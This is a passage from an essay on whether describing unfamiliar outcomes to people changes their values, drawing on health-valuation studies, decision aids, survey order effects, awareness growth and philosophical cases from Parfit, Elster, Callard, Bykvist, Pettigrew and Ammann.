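The time trade-off also doesn't distinguish a better life from changed values. A patient with twenty years left who gave the average answers would at first have given up about eleven of them for perfect health, and later only about six. He may have learned to manage a wheelchair, or walking may have come to matter less to him. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout count both as adaptation, but only the second is a change in his final values.

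### Telling the public about adaptation

If healthy people overlook adaptation, telling them about it should raise their ratings. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, asked 359 people to compare programmes that saved the lives of healthy people with programmes that saved people with paraplegia. Half first did an exercise that encouraged them to think about how well they adapt to bad events and how they might adapt to paraplegia. This half then placed a higher value on saving people with paraplegia.

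In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008), the same researchers tried an adaptation exercise with 1,117 people, covering four chronic conditions. This time the exercise did not change the values people gave the conditions. The researchers suspect that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect a condition to feel like, but not how much they would give up to avoid it.

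That combination can be consistent. The farmer could accept that he would be cheerful in a wheelchair and still give up several years of life to walk his own fields, because he cares about walking them as well as being cheerful. *Thinking about it* describes the same pattern, in which people would sacrifice a good deal of life expectancy to relieve conditions whose emotional effects largely fade. The farmer therefore couldn't learn from an accurate forecast of his feelings how much they should count against the other things he cares about.

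McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010), in *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, recruited 200 residents of two towns in South Yorkshire. Half of them valued mild, moderate and severe states of rheumatoid arthritis without being told the disease's name. They then listened to three recordings of patients, discussed the recordings with the interviewer and valued the same states again. They gave most of the states higher values the second time.

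People might have raised their second answers to please the interviewer. The other half of the sample therefore heard the recordings before giving any values, and their first answers did not differ detectably from the first group's second answers. This makes it less likely that the first group raised their answers just to show that they had listened, though both groups may have guessed what the interviewer hoped to hear.

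The recordings included both descriptions of life with arthritis and advice on how to respond to it. In one, a woman recalls needing about five minutes to get out of a chair. In another, a patient who took up swimming describes working up to a mile by Christmas. The third patient says that people can fight the disease, give in to it or come to terms with it, and recommends the last. A listener who took that advice might have raised her values because she had adopted a new attitude rather than because she knew more about arthritis.

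McTaggart Cowan and colleagues also acknowledge that the recordings may have been too positive, because they came from a website meant to support patients. Patients adapt to some illnesses much more than others. A study summarised by OHE, a health economics research organisation, found adaptation to diabetes, asthma and migraine but not to depression or cancer. A cheerful recording about depression could therefore make the public's ratings less accurate.

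### The dementia video

In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (2009), Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues tested whether seeing an illness affects people differently from hearing about it. They asked 200 people aged 65 or over, at clinics around Boston, what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. An interviewer read everyone a description of patients with the disease, who cannot communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Of the 200, 94 then watched a two-minute video of a woman with advanced dementia. She doesn't respond when people talk to her, and others push her wheelchair and feed her puréed food.

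| | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort care only | 64% | 86% |
| Chose limited care, such as antibiotics but no resuscitation | 19% | 9% |
| Chose every treatment that might prolong life | 14% | 4% |
| Average score on five factual questions | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Changed their choice within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The factual scores suggest that the video conveyed information. So does the fact that people with greater health literacy, who presumably followed the spoken description better, were also more likely to choose comfort care. If understanding the words and seeing the pictures led people to the same choice, the pictures may have worked partly by helping people understand. (Health literacy went along with education, race and better health, so this is only a hint.)

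But the video's narration repeated the spoken description, so the people who watched it heard the facts twice, while the other group heard them once. Repetition alone might explain some of the difference in scores.

The video may also have changed how much people minded facts they had already understood. A man who answers all five questions correctly after hearing the description might choose life-prolonging care, then see the spoon and the puréed food and change his mind. The trial can't show whether the video corrected a vague idea of what "unable to feed herself" meant, or whether it disgusted him and the disgust influenced his choice more than he would want.

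Volandes and colleagues point out that videos can favour a particular perspective. Two minutes of a patient enjoying music would have been just as truthful. A trial comparing two accurate videos with the same narration could show how much the choice of scenes matters. It should also use independent interviewers, because Volandes filmed and edited this video, was one of the two interviewers and made all the follow-up calls.

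A deeper limitation is that the video shows only how advanced dementia looks to a visitor. Viewers can't tell from it what the woman feels, and she can't tell them. The video is therefore much more useful to a viewer whose choice depends on not wanting his children to see him like that than to one who wants to know whether he would suffer.

A later trial gave a similar result with people who already had the illness. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* (El-Jawahri et al., 2016) reports on 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. Among those who received a video and a checklist as well as a spoken description, 22 per cent chose life-prolonging care, compared with 41 per cent of those who heard only the description. These patients had experienced heart failure, but not its last stage.

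### Choices near the end of life

Volandes and colleagues take the steadier answers in the video group as a sign that those answers better reflected people's values. They might, but a memorable image could also make people stick to an answer, much as people in the pricing experiments seem to have stuck to whatever price they gave first.

Many seriously ill people change their answers when asked again what they want at the end of life. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

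Random error would produce that pattern even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose a patient has a settled preference between two options but gives the wrong answer 15 per cent of the time. The chance that two answers differ is about 26 per cent, and the chance that five answers are not all the same is about 56 per cent.

Error can't explain all the changes, though, because some followed events in patients' lives. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless moved towards preferring a better quality of life over a longer life. Patients with mistaken ideas about their prognosis were more likely to switch to aggressive treatment, which looks like a mistake about how to achieve their goals.

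Murali and colleagues found no sign that broad goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, were steadier than preferences for particular treatments. This counts against the view that people's ends stay fixed while their views about means change. But some goals may be steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Over that period, 86 per cent gave a stable rating to the importance of being comfortable, but only 61 per cent did so for extending life. People may want more life mainly for what they can do with it, so it makes sense for that wish to vary with their health.

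Written instructions change less often. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used American survey data on 5,646 older adults who reported at least twice whether their living wills limited treatment. Over eight years, 700 of them, about 12 per cent, changed their instructions. Their wishes may have changed more often, since people can change their minds without updating the document.

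Patients also seem more willing to accept treatment in their current state than in one they imagine. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or continued dialysis in their present condition, but fewer would in a hypothetical one such as terminal illness or dependency. They may be right that those conditions are worse, or they may be making the same mistake about them that healthy people make.

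### One stranger's rating

If people are bad at imagining unfamiliar conditions, they might do better to ask someone who has experienced them. In the first experiment of *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had women students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to *Time*, some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him.

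The women who saw only the number made more accurate predictions. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them. Yet participants expected the description to be more useful than the other person's reaction. The researchers' report to the National Science Foundation, which funded later work, says that a Korean sample gave the same results and that strangers' reports were as useful as friends'.

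The experiments were small, with 25 women in the first and 88 students in the second. Psychologists also dispute how bad people are at predicting their feelings. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that the usual method obscures features of emotion that people can predict accurately.

Real choices rarely resemble Gilbert's experiment, because people usually have both a description and other people's reactions. In five studies, Walsh and Ayton (2009, *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*) asked people to predict how various health conditions would affect their happiness. Reports from people with the condition improved the predictions, but participants gave these reports too little weight, especially when they also had a description. An interviewer who gives the farmer a detailed description of long lives may therefore make him rely less on reports from people who have lived them.

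A speed date is also a favourable case for relying on strangers. Five minutes with a dull man won't change what a woman wants from a date, so a woman who has already rated him is still much like the one about to meet him. But ten years of paralysis may change a patient's priorities, so a newly injured man who relies on that patient's rating faces the same problem as the farmer with his contented neighbours.

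### Decision aids

Patient decision aids combine these methods. They describe the options, give the chances of benefit and harm, and help patients work out what matters most to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100, and people who used them were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

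Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* bases its result for knowledge on 107 trials, and that result is secure. It reports only moderate confidence in its result for values because only 21 trials contributed to it. The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

Many decision aids include an exercise to make a patient's values explicit. *Clarifying Values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) found 13 trials that compared decision support with and without such exercises, with mixed results. A later review with the same title (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) recommends including one. It found that choices matched values most often with multicriteria decision analysis, in which patients typically give each consideration a weight, score the options on each and add up the results, much as in the farmer's formula.

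These results are hard to interpret if the aid also shapes the values. Suppose a woman with a bad knee is deciding whether to have it replaced. Before she sees an aid, she gives pain relief a weight of 4 and avoiding an operation a weight of 6. If she sees an accurate aid that includes an interview with a man who is hiking again after his knee replacement, the weights become 7 and 3, and she chooses surgery. If she instead sees an accurate aid that includes a woman whose new joint became infected, the weights become 2 and 8, and she declines. If researchers ask about her values after she sees the aid, her choice matches them in either case, so both aids count as successes even though they lead her to opposite choices.

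With multicriteria analysis, the patient may also see which option scores highest under her own weights before she chooses. If she then picks that option, her choice is consistent with her weights, but the exercise may have led her to invent them.

The aids can still help. Without one, the woman might have had surgery because her doctor seemed to expect it, even though she minded the operation more than the pain. An aid that helped her notice this would improve her decision. To distinguish that from a change in her values, researchers could ask how much she minds the operation and the pain before she uses the aid, straight afterwards and some weeks later, and check whether her choice matches her first answers. They could also randomly assign patients to aids that present the same facts through different people's stories.

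Even the earliest weights might not show whether the aid changed her values. If she had never thought about knee surgery before, she may have made up the 4 and the 6 on the spot, in which case an aid that led her away from them would not have overridden anything she cared about. The researchers would need to ask her for the weights more than once before she saw the aid, to find out whether she had any.

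### What the farmer can learn from a description

An interviewer can tell the farmer how likely he is to stay healthy for a long time, what a man of two hundred could lift and how often he would see his grandchildren. A spoken description is also good for correcting the focusing illusion, because it can include an ordinary Tuesday as well as the ways long lives differ from his own. A film could show him how someone that old looks and moves, which he may picture wrongly even if he listens carefully.

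Descriptions are worse at conveying how strongly a person would feel about a life while living it, and how that feeling would change over decades. Patients can supply much of this for an illness, so a description and several patients' reports can probably inform most people well enough. This works less well when the condition leaves people unable to describe their experience, as advanced dementia does, or changes what they care about.

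The farmer has no such reports from societies where people live for centuries. The interviewer could hire an actor to play a contented man of 240, but the film would show only what its makers imagine being that old is like, and they are no better placed to know than the farmer is.

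## How many outcomes can be explained, and in what order

Even a perfect description of a long-lived society would tell the farmer about only one possible society. Suppose such societies differ in just ten yes-or-no features, such as whether people stay fit, whether most of them have children and whether the old must hand over their land at some age. Each feature doubles the number of possible societies, so ten features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If each society took five minutes to explain, the interviewer would need about 85 hours, or 43 two-hour evenings. With twenty features there would be over a million societies, and explaining them would take about ten years without a break.

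The interviewer could save time by explaining features instead of whole societies. Ten features with two settings each need twenty explanations, which take 100 minutes. But this works only if the farmer's view of one feature doesn't depend on the others. He may accept old men keeping their land if few people have children, but object strongly if every farm has six grown grandsons waiting for it. Covering every pair of features would take 180 explanations and 15 hours, and would still miss anything that depends on three features at once. So someone has to choose which societies the farmer hears about and summarise the rest.

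### What a selection leaves out

People fill gaps in a description with guesses. Political scientists run into this in conjoint experiments, where people choose between invented candidates after reading a list of each one's attributes. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point*, call the problem "masking". If voters learn a candidate's party but not her position on gay marriage, some will guess it from her party, and party will seem to matter a great deal. Once the list includes her position, party matters less, although the voters care about the same things as before. Bansak and colleagues don't regard either result as wrong, because the two lists are used to answer different questions.

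The farmer might hear about a society in which few people have children, assume that it is godless and reject it. If the interviewer adds that the churches are full, he may hardly mind the low birth rate. Someone who compared his two answers might conclude that family had become less important to him, when he had only stopped assuming the society was godless. An interviewer could also get the answer they wanted without saying anything false, by leaving out whichever feature would correct a wrong assumption that favored that answer.

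Summaries can steer people too. If three of the ten features are frailty, empty churches and quarrels over land, the interviewer can truthfully say that 896 of the 1,024 possible societies have at least one of these problems, or that each problem is absent from half of them. The first summary sounds much worse, and neither shows how likely each society is.

### How much people can take in

Longer descriptions leave less room for guessing, but they may tire people into taking shortcuts. To measure this, Bansak and colleagues described candidates and hotel rooms by four attributes that mattered and up to 35 fillers, such as the name of a candidate's elementary school. They used only fillers that people in an earlier test couldn't guess from the four main attributes. As the list grew, choices became slightly harder to predict, but people still used the attributes that mattered, such as a candidate's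 policies or the view from the room. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports only limited increases in shortcuts when people made as many as 30 choices.

This is encouraging, but while people can safely skip the name of a school, the farmer couldn't skip any of the ten features, since each might change what he thinks of the others. The participants also knew what a senator or a hotel room was before they started.

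Research on choice overload asks whether people do worse when they have more options. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found a significant effect after accounting for circumstances that strengthen or weaken it. Both findings could be right, since an average near zero can combine cases where more options hurt with cases where they help. But these studies mostly measured things like satisfaction, regret and whether people put off choosing, which don't show how well people understood their options. For example, the farmer could be satisfied with his choice among thirty societies even if he understood only four of them.

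### The order of the descriptions

If the farmer hears about many societies, he has to hear about them in some order. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, asked people to make a series of choices about improvements to their tap water. They tested whether people's answers were affected by a choice's position in the series and by the choices before it, and found robust evidence that order mattered. Showing people all the choices in advance changed the pattern of these effects but didn't remove them.

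The order of questions can matter even before people hear about any of the options. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* describes an online survey about climate change in which the order of the preliminary questions affected people's opinions of the policies' features, and so substantially changed how much they would pay for the policies.

These results concern choices and prices, which irrelevant numbers can also shift, so they don't show that final values depend on order. Path dependence would require a difference that remains after everyone has heard everything. The deliberative event in New Haven had the right structure to test for this, because two halves of the group discussed the same two topics in opposite orders. But J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* compares the halves at the end of the first session, when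 each had discussed only one topic. A test for path dependence would compare them at the end of the weekend, when both had discussed both topics. But with only 133 participants, that comparison would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five.

### Whether balance cancels bias

Participants in the New Haven event received balanced briefing material and could question competing experts, yet their average opinion on revenue sharing still moved. So people's views can change even when they hear both sides. The change doesn't show that the event was biased, since the better arguments may have been on one side.

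Real discussions are also less balanced than their organisers hope. *Deliberative Distortions* describes an unattainable ideal in which people make and counter every argument and weigh them all without coercion. It places most ordinary discussions much closer to the opposite extreme, in which nobody says anything of substance.

Giving each side equal time cancels their effects only if both are equally persuasive and order makes no difference. For example, a description of a healthy society might raise the weight someone gives to family by 0.3 standard deviations and a description of a frail one might lower it by 0.3, but whichever comes second might have only half its usual effect. People who heard about the healthy society first would then end at +0.15, and people who heard about the frail one first would end at −0.15. Randomising the order among a thousand farmers would keep the survey's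 average from shifting, but it wouldn't stop each farmer from changing the weight he gives to family.

### Small shifts that add up

Nobody would notice a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in their values. The table uses invented numbers to show the total shift, in standard deviations, if every explanation causes a shift of that size and none of it fades.

| Number of explanations | Random directions (typical total) | 60 per cent push one way (average total) | All push one way |
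|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8 |

When the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of explanations: 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. When they all push the same way, nothing cancels, and the total is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the farmer started in the middle of the population, a shift of 0.2 would put him ahead of about 58 per cent of people in how much he values family, and a shift of 2 would put him ahead of about 98 per cent. (A shift of 8 would take him off any real scale, so the model must fail before then.)

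The direction of the shifts therefore matters more than their size. If all 100 explanations push the same way, halving every shift reduces the total from 2 to 1, while making the directions random reduces it to 0.2. An interviewer will achieve more by making sure that his mistakes don't all favour the same side than by making each description a little less moving. This is hard if one person with one set of sympathies writes all the descriptions.

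Even if the descriptions push in random directions, a whole population's values may still shift. If each description pushes every listener the same way, and everyone hears the same hundred descriptions, they may all move by 0.2 in the same direction, and averaging their answers won't remove the shift. If each person heard a different random selection, their shifts would differ and mostly cancel in the average.

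The model also assumes that shifts last. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded before each new explanation, the total could never exceed 0.2, even if every explanation pushed in the same direction. The total therefore depends heavily on how quickly real shifts fade, but most of the experiments on informing people tested only one or a few sessions.

### Possibilities the farmer had never conceived

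So far the interviewer has had a complete list of features. But he may describe some things the farmer had never thought of, even as unlikely possibilities. Decision theorists call becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth". Bayes' rule doesn't cover it, because the rule applies only to possibilities a person already has in mind.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck or for reaching India but not for finding a continent he had never heard of. They propose a rule for such cases. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should shrink in proportion, so that for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B:

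P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is the person's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is their probability after it. After the good medical news, the farmer gave long health a probability of 0.8 and long frailty 0.2. Now the interviewer mentions that doctors might instead put people to sleep for decades at a time, so that a man could live through three centuries but be awake for only eighty years. If the farmer gives this a probability of 0.2, long health falls to 0.64 and long frailty to 0.16, which is still four to one. The rule doesn't determine whether 0.2 is the right probability for the long sleep. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities people start with either.

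The farmer also needs to decide how good or bad the long sleep would be. With his original weights, long health was worth 15 to him and long frailty −35, so the new score of aiming at long lives is:

0.64 × 15 + 0.16 × (−35) + 0.2 × V = 4 + 0.2 × V

The farmer can't work out V, the value of the long sleep, from probabilities alone. Suppose he would be as healthy as he is today, which adds nothing, but would sleep through most of his grandchildren's childhoods, which scores −3 on family and so contributes −15. The remaining value is the lifespan God appoints, and he has never had to ask whether God counts the years a man is asleep. If God counts only waking years, V is −15, the score is +1 and the farmer says yes. If God counts every year, V is −25, the score is −1 and he says no. His old value doesn't cover this case, so he has to extend it, and two farmers with identical weights could extend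 it differently.

Karni and Vierø leave this valuation to the person. They also assume that a person's ranking of gambles among the old outcomes stays the same when new ones appear. This is a reasonable simplification in a theory about beliefs, but it means the theory is no evidence that new possibilities don't change old values. Thinking about the sleepers might make the farmer care more about being awake to see his family grow up, which might also change how he values the old outcomes.

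Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the rule for probabilities fails in general. In one of their examples, someone whose partner had said she would be working late sees her entering their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although the person was aware of both possibilities from the start. Similarly, the farmer might think that doctors who could put a body to sleep for decades must understand ageing well, and so raise the odds of long health over long frailty from 4:1 to 9:1.

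A defender of the rule could split this into two steps: the farmer first becomes aware of the long sleep without changing his odds, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing prompts the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that philosophers need a theory of how people revise the set of possibilities they are aware of before stating a rule for extending beliefs to that set. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about their original probabilities may appear to break the rule. So a change in the farmer's odds when he hears of something new doesn't by itself show that he is irrational or that the interviewer has manipulated him.

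People can also expect to learn of things they can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that someone who expects nothing to change except their awareness shouldn't expect to reverse a preference. If the farmer thinks he would say yes after hearing about possibilities he can't now name, he has a reason to say yes already. If he still prefers to say no, he should be willing to pay to stop his better-informed self from choosing. But they take people's basic values as given and set aside cases in which new awareness changes them. The farmer can therefore rely on their principle only if he already knows that the interviews won't change his basic values.

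### A test with different orders and subsets

A randomised experiment could settle part of the matter. Researchers would divide people into four groups, and three of the groups would spend an evening hearing about twenty societies. The first two groups would hear about the same societies in opposite orders, and the third would hear about a different set. The control group would spend the evening learning about something unrelated, such as the history of bridges. Everyone would answer questions about their final values before the evening, straight after it and six months later. Like the questions about caged hens, these would specify which facts to assume.

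| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The two orders lead to different values | Path dependence |
| The two sets lead to different values | The choice of societies steers people |
| The three informed groups agree but differ from the control group | Being informed shifted everyone the same way |
| A difference on the night has gone six months later | The effect was temporary |

If the first two groups agreed, that would rule out any path dependence large enough for the experiment to detect. It wouldn't rule out an equal shift in both groups, such as valuing family more. Comparing their answers with the ones they gave beforehand wouldn't settle this, since six months of news and ageing could also have changed them. The researchers would need the control group to tell how much of the change came from the informing. They should also compare how widely answers vary within each group,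 in case the order pushed some people one way and others the opposite way.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 altogether. They would need to recruit twice as many if half didn't come back. The long follow-up is feasible, since *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* reports that the organisers of America in One Room carried one out after about a year.

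If the researchers drew many such sets at random from the 1,024 societies, they could generalise to the rest, but not to features that nobody had thought to include.

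## Which changes count as a loss of values

An experiment like this could show that the farmer's values had changed, but not whether he had lost anything. Suppose that after the interviews he gives his family a weight of 30 instead of 5. To decide whether this was a loss, the interviewer could ask whether the farmer would have approved of the change beforehand, whether he approves now, or both. The interviewer could instead ask whether the change came about without deception, pressure or exploitation of the farmer's biases.

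These four tests are all ways of spelling out endorsed preservation. Philosophers have described three other changes that show how differently they work.

### A Russian, a fox and a music student

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self", but in middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

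Most people think that a person in his right mind can always cancel a promise made to him. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold is an exception because addiction clouds his judgement, but the Russian's judgement is clear. Parfit argues that the Russian's wife can consider herself still bound by her promise only if she thinks that the young man she married has, in a sense, ceased to exist.

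Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the younger and older Russian are different enough for this, the younger one had no right to give away the older one's land. Twenty years would have changed the wife too, so perhaps she never made the promise. And if losing one's ideals is like dying, she is now the Russian's widow rather than his wife, whose consent the document requires.

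The fox in the fable cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses him to criticise utilitarianism in *Sour grapes* (2010), an essay first published in 1982. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping grapes from a fox who doesn't want them, but he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. It happens without the fox noticing, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains himself not to want what he can't get. If everyone's wants adapted completely to their circumstances, every policy would satisfy them and their wants would be no help in choosing one. (In the fable, the fox has only acquired a convenient belief about the grapes. To make this a change in final values, suppose he really loses his taste for sweet fruit.)

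The example of the music student comes from the philosopher Agnes Callard. *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes someone who takes music appreciation classes and struggles to stay awake at symphonies. She doesn't enjoy them yet, but she is trying to become a person who does. Callard (2018) explains in *The Problem of Self-Creation* why such a change is puzzling. If the student's new value follows from values she already had, she is only working out the implications of who she was. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing.

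Callard's solution, in *Proleptic Reasons*, is that the student acts on a special kind of reason. The student knows that her appreciation of music is defective and feels the need to improve it, although she can't yet fully grasp what she is missing. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes haven't changed and that she is becoming a more skilled listener. Callard denies that learning to value something new can consist in satisfying the values one already has. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, objects that the students in Callard's account have intellectual respect for their pursuits but no actual desire to engage in them.

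The table assumes that the middle-aged Russian thinks his old ideals were naive.

| Change | Would the earlier self approve? | Does the later self approve? | Do both? | Was the process fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Russian loses his ideals | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The fox stops wanting grapes | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless self-deception counts |
| The student comes to love music | Yes, as far as she can judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
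| The farmer gives family more weight | No, or he had no settled view | Yes | No | It depends on what the interviewer chose to describe |

### What each test gets wrong

All four pass the test of later approval, so that test can't distinguish the student from the fox. Pettigrew explains that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the same problem about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything.

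People's later approval of a choice can mislead even when nobody has influenced them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. Because of the virus, a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but there is no risk if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love her child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have given her a different child. Her gladness would be sincere, but it doesn't give her a reason to conceive now.

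Earlier approval seems to give the right result for the Russian socialist, at least for readers who want the peasants to have the land. But it would give the same result for a young landowner who believes in the privileges of the nobility, fears that he will grow soft-hearted, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, then begs her in middle age to let him do it. Few people would call his later self corrupted. The other three tests don't distinguish between the two men either, because none of them depends on what the men value.

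Few changes in values have the person's approval both before and after, but Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, easily meets this test. He values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but he would like to care about frivolity a little more, so he considers spending time with a friend who has the balance he admires. A young man who admires gangsters, works at becoming ruthless and enjoys the result would also pass. Callard wouldn't call this aspiration. According to *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, people can aspire only where there is something of value to learn, and a gangster's life offers nothing like that. This distinguishes the music student from the gangster only if we assume that music is worth loving and crime isn't.

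The fox is the hardest case for the test of fair process, because nobody deceived him, pressed him or exploited him. His change would fail the test if we also counted biases that nobody exploits. But the test might then also fail a paralysed patient who comes to care less about walking, and it would be odd to tell her that she is content only by mistake.

### Bykvist's marriage case

Approval is even less useful when the choice affects the preferences by which the person will later judge it. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that if she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short and wish she were single. If she stays single, she will keep less exacting standards and wish she were married. The table uses his numbers for a case of this type. A positive number means that she favours a life, and a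 negative number means that she is against it.

| | Her view of single life | Her view of married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | −2 | 0 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

In one case, a woman will later think she should have chosen the other option, whichever she picks. In a companion case, a man chooses between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he picks. In both cases, the person's preferences are supposed to determine which life is better, but they depend on the choice, so they provide no stable standard for making it.

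If we swap the −2 and the 0, two plausible principles contradict each other. The first is that one life is better for someone than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. She would now prefer single life whether or not she married, so single life would be better for her. The second is that a life is good for someone only if she favours it while living it. She would favour married life while married but be indifferent to single life while single, so married life would be good for her and single life wouldn't, which means single life can't be the better one.

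Bykvist considers whether better information would remove the conflict. It would for a bachelor who wants to marry only if he will still want to be married afterwards. But people's ideals don't depend on whether they will keep them. Someone who wants to be honest in old age wants this even if he will by then be a liar who doesn't care about honesty. Going by a person's actual preferences doesn't work either. Marriage would then be better for her if she marries and worse if she doesn't, or the reverse, so she would have to know what she was going to do before she could decide.

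His own solution is to ignore what each self thinks of the other's life. He compares how much she would favour married life if married (6) with how much she would favour single life if single (−2 in the original table). On his view, she should therefore marry, even though she would then wish she hadn't.

This method is consistent, and it may be right about which life would be better for her. It helps less in deciding whether someone has lost their values. It implies that the Russian is better off losing his ideals if he would enjoy being a landlord more than he would have enjoyed being a socialist. The fox also does well if he adapts thoroughly enough. Bykvist can exclude the fox because he assumes from the start that the preferences in his tables are rational, autonomous and authentic, but then he needs another test to determine which preferences qualify.

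### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person should evaluate every option using the probabilities they accept now and a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he compares this to a moral duty. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put the present self where it is.

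He applies this to Fernando, a modern counterpart of the Russian. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision after signing. Fernando would like to sign, but he knows that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. In the table, which uses invented numbers, not signing scores zero.

| | Score for signing | Weights that favour the present | Weights that favour the future |
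|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando at twenty | +4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fernando now | +8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fernando when retired | −10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | +1.8 | −1.8 |

He should sign under the first set of weights but not under the second. The main objection to the proposal is that people who disagree about whether the young Russian or the old one should prevail will disagree in the same way about the weights, so averaging doesn't help them. Pettigrew knows this, and devotes the second half of his book to how to set the weights.

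The average also depends on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. If the farmer's selves each score "a long life", each score depends on that self's guess about the chance of frailty. Pettigrew replies that people should average scores only for outcomes described in enough detail to include everything that any of their selves cares about. This would be hard for the farmer, because the interviewer would need weeks to describe societies that differ in just ten ways.

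Pettigrew proposes judging nudges by the weighted average instead of by later approval. This is an improvement, since the changed self no longer decides alone. But if an interviewer turned the farmer into a fanatic, the farmer's future score could rise from +8 to +80, and the average would then favour the conversion. Giving less weight to selves produced by manipulation would prevent this, but it requires a way to recognise manipulation.

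### Ammann on legitimate change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define a fair process. She judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it came about. In one of her examples, a person suspects that jazz is worth appreciating, listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. In another, a person joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both people end up loving jazz, so the new value can't be what makes the second change illegitimate. Ammann thinks the main difference is that the first person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In a third example, a person becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Ammann places this case between the other two.

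Some good changes are dangerous to stop halfway, which one reader compares to stopping in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that her criterion would rule out some improvements, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she thinks it is worth giving these up to avoid much worse outcomes.

Gradual change is a more serious difficulty. The farmer can send the interviewer home on any evening, but if each evening raises the weight he gives his family by a fifth, he will be using already raised weights to decide whether to continue. Being able to stop protects him from changes he notices and dislikes, but it does little if the interviews also change what he dislikes.

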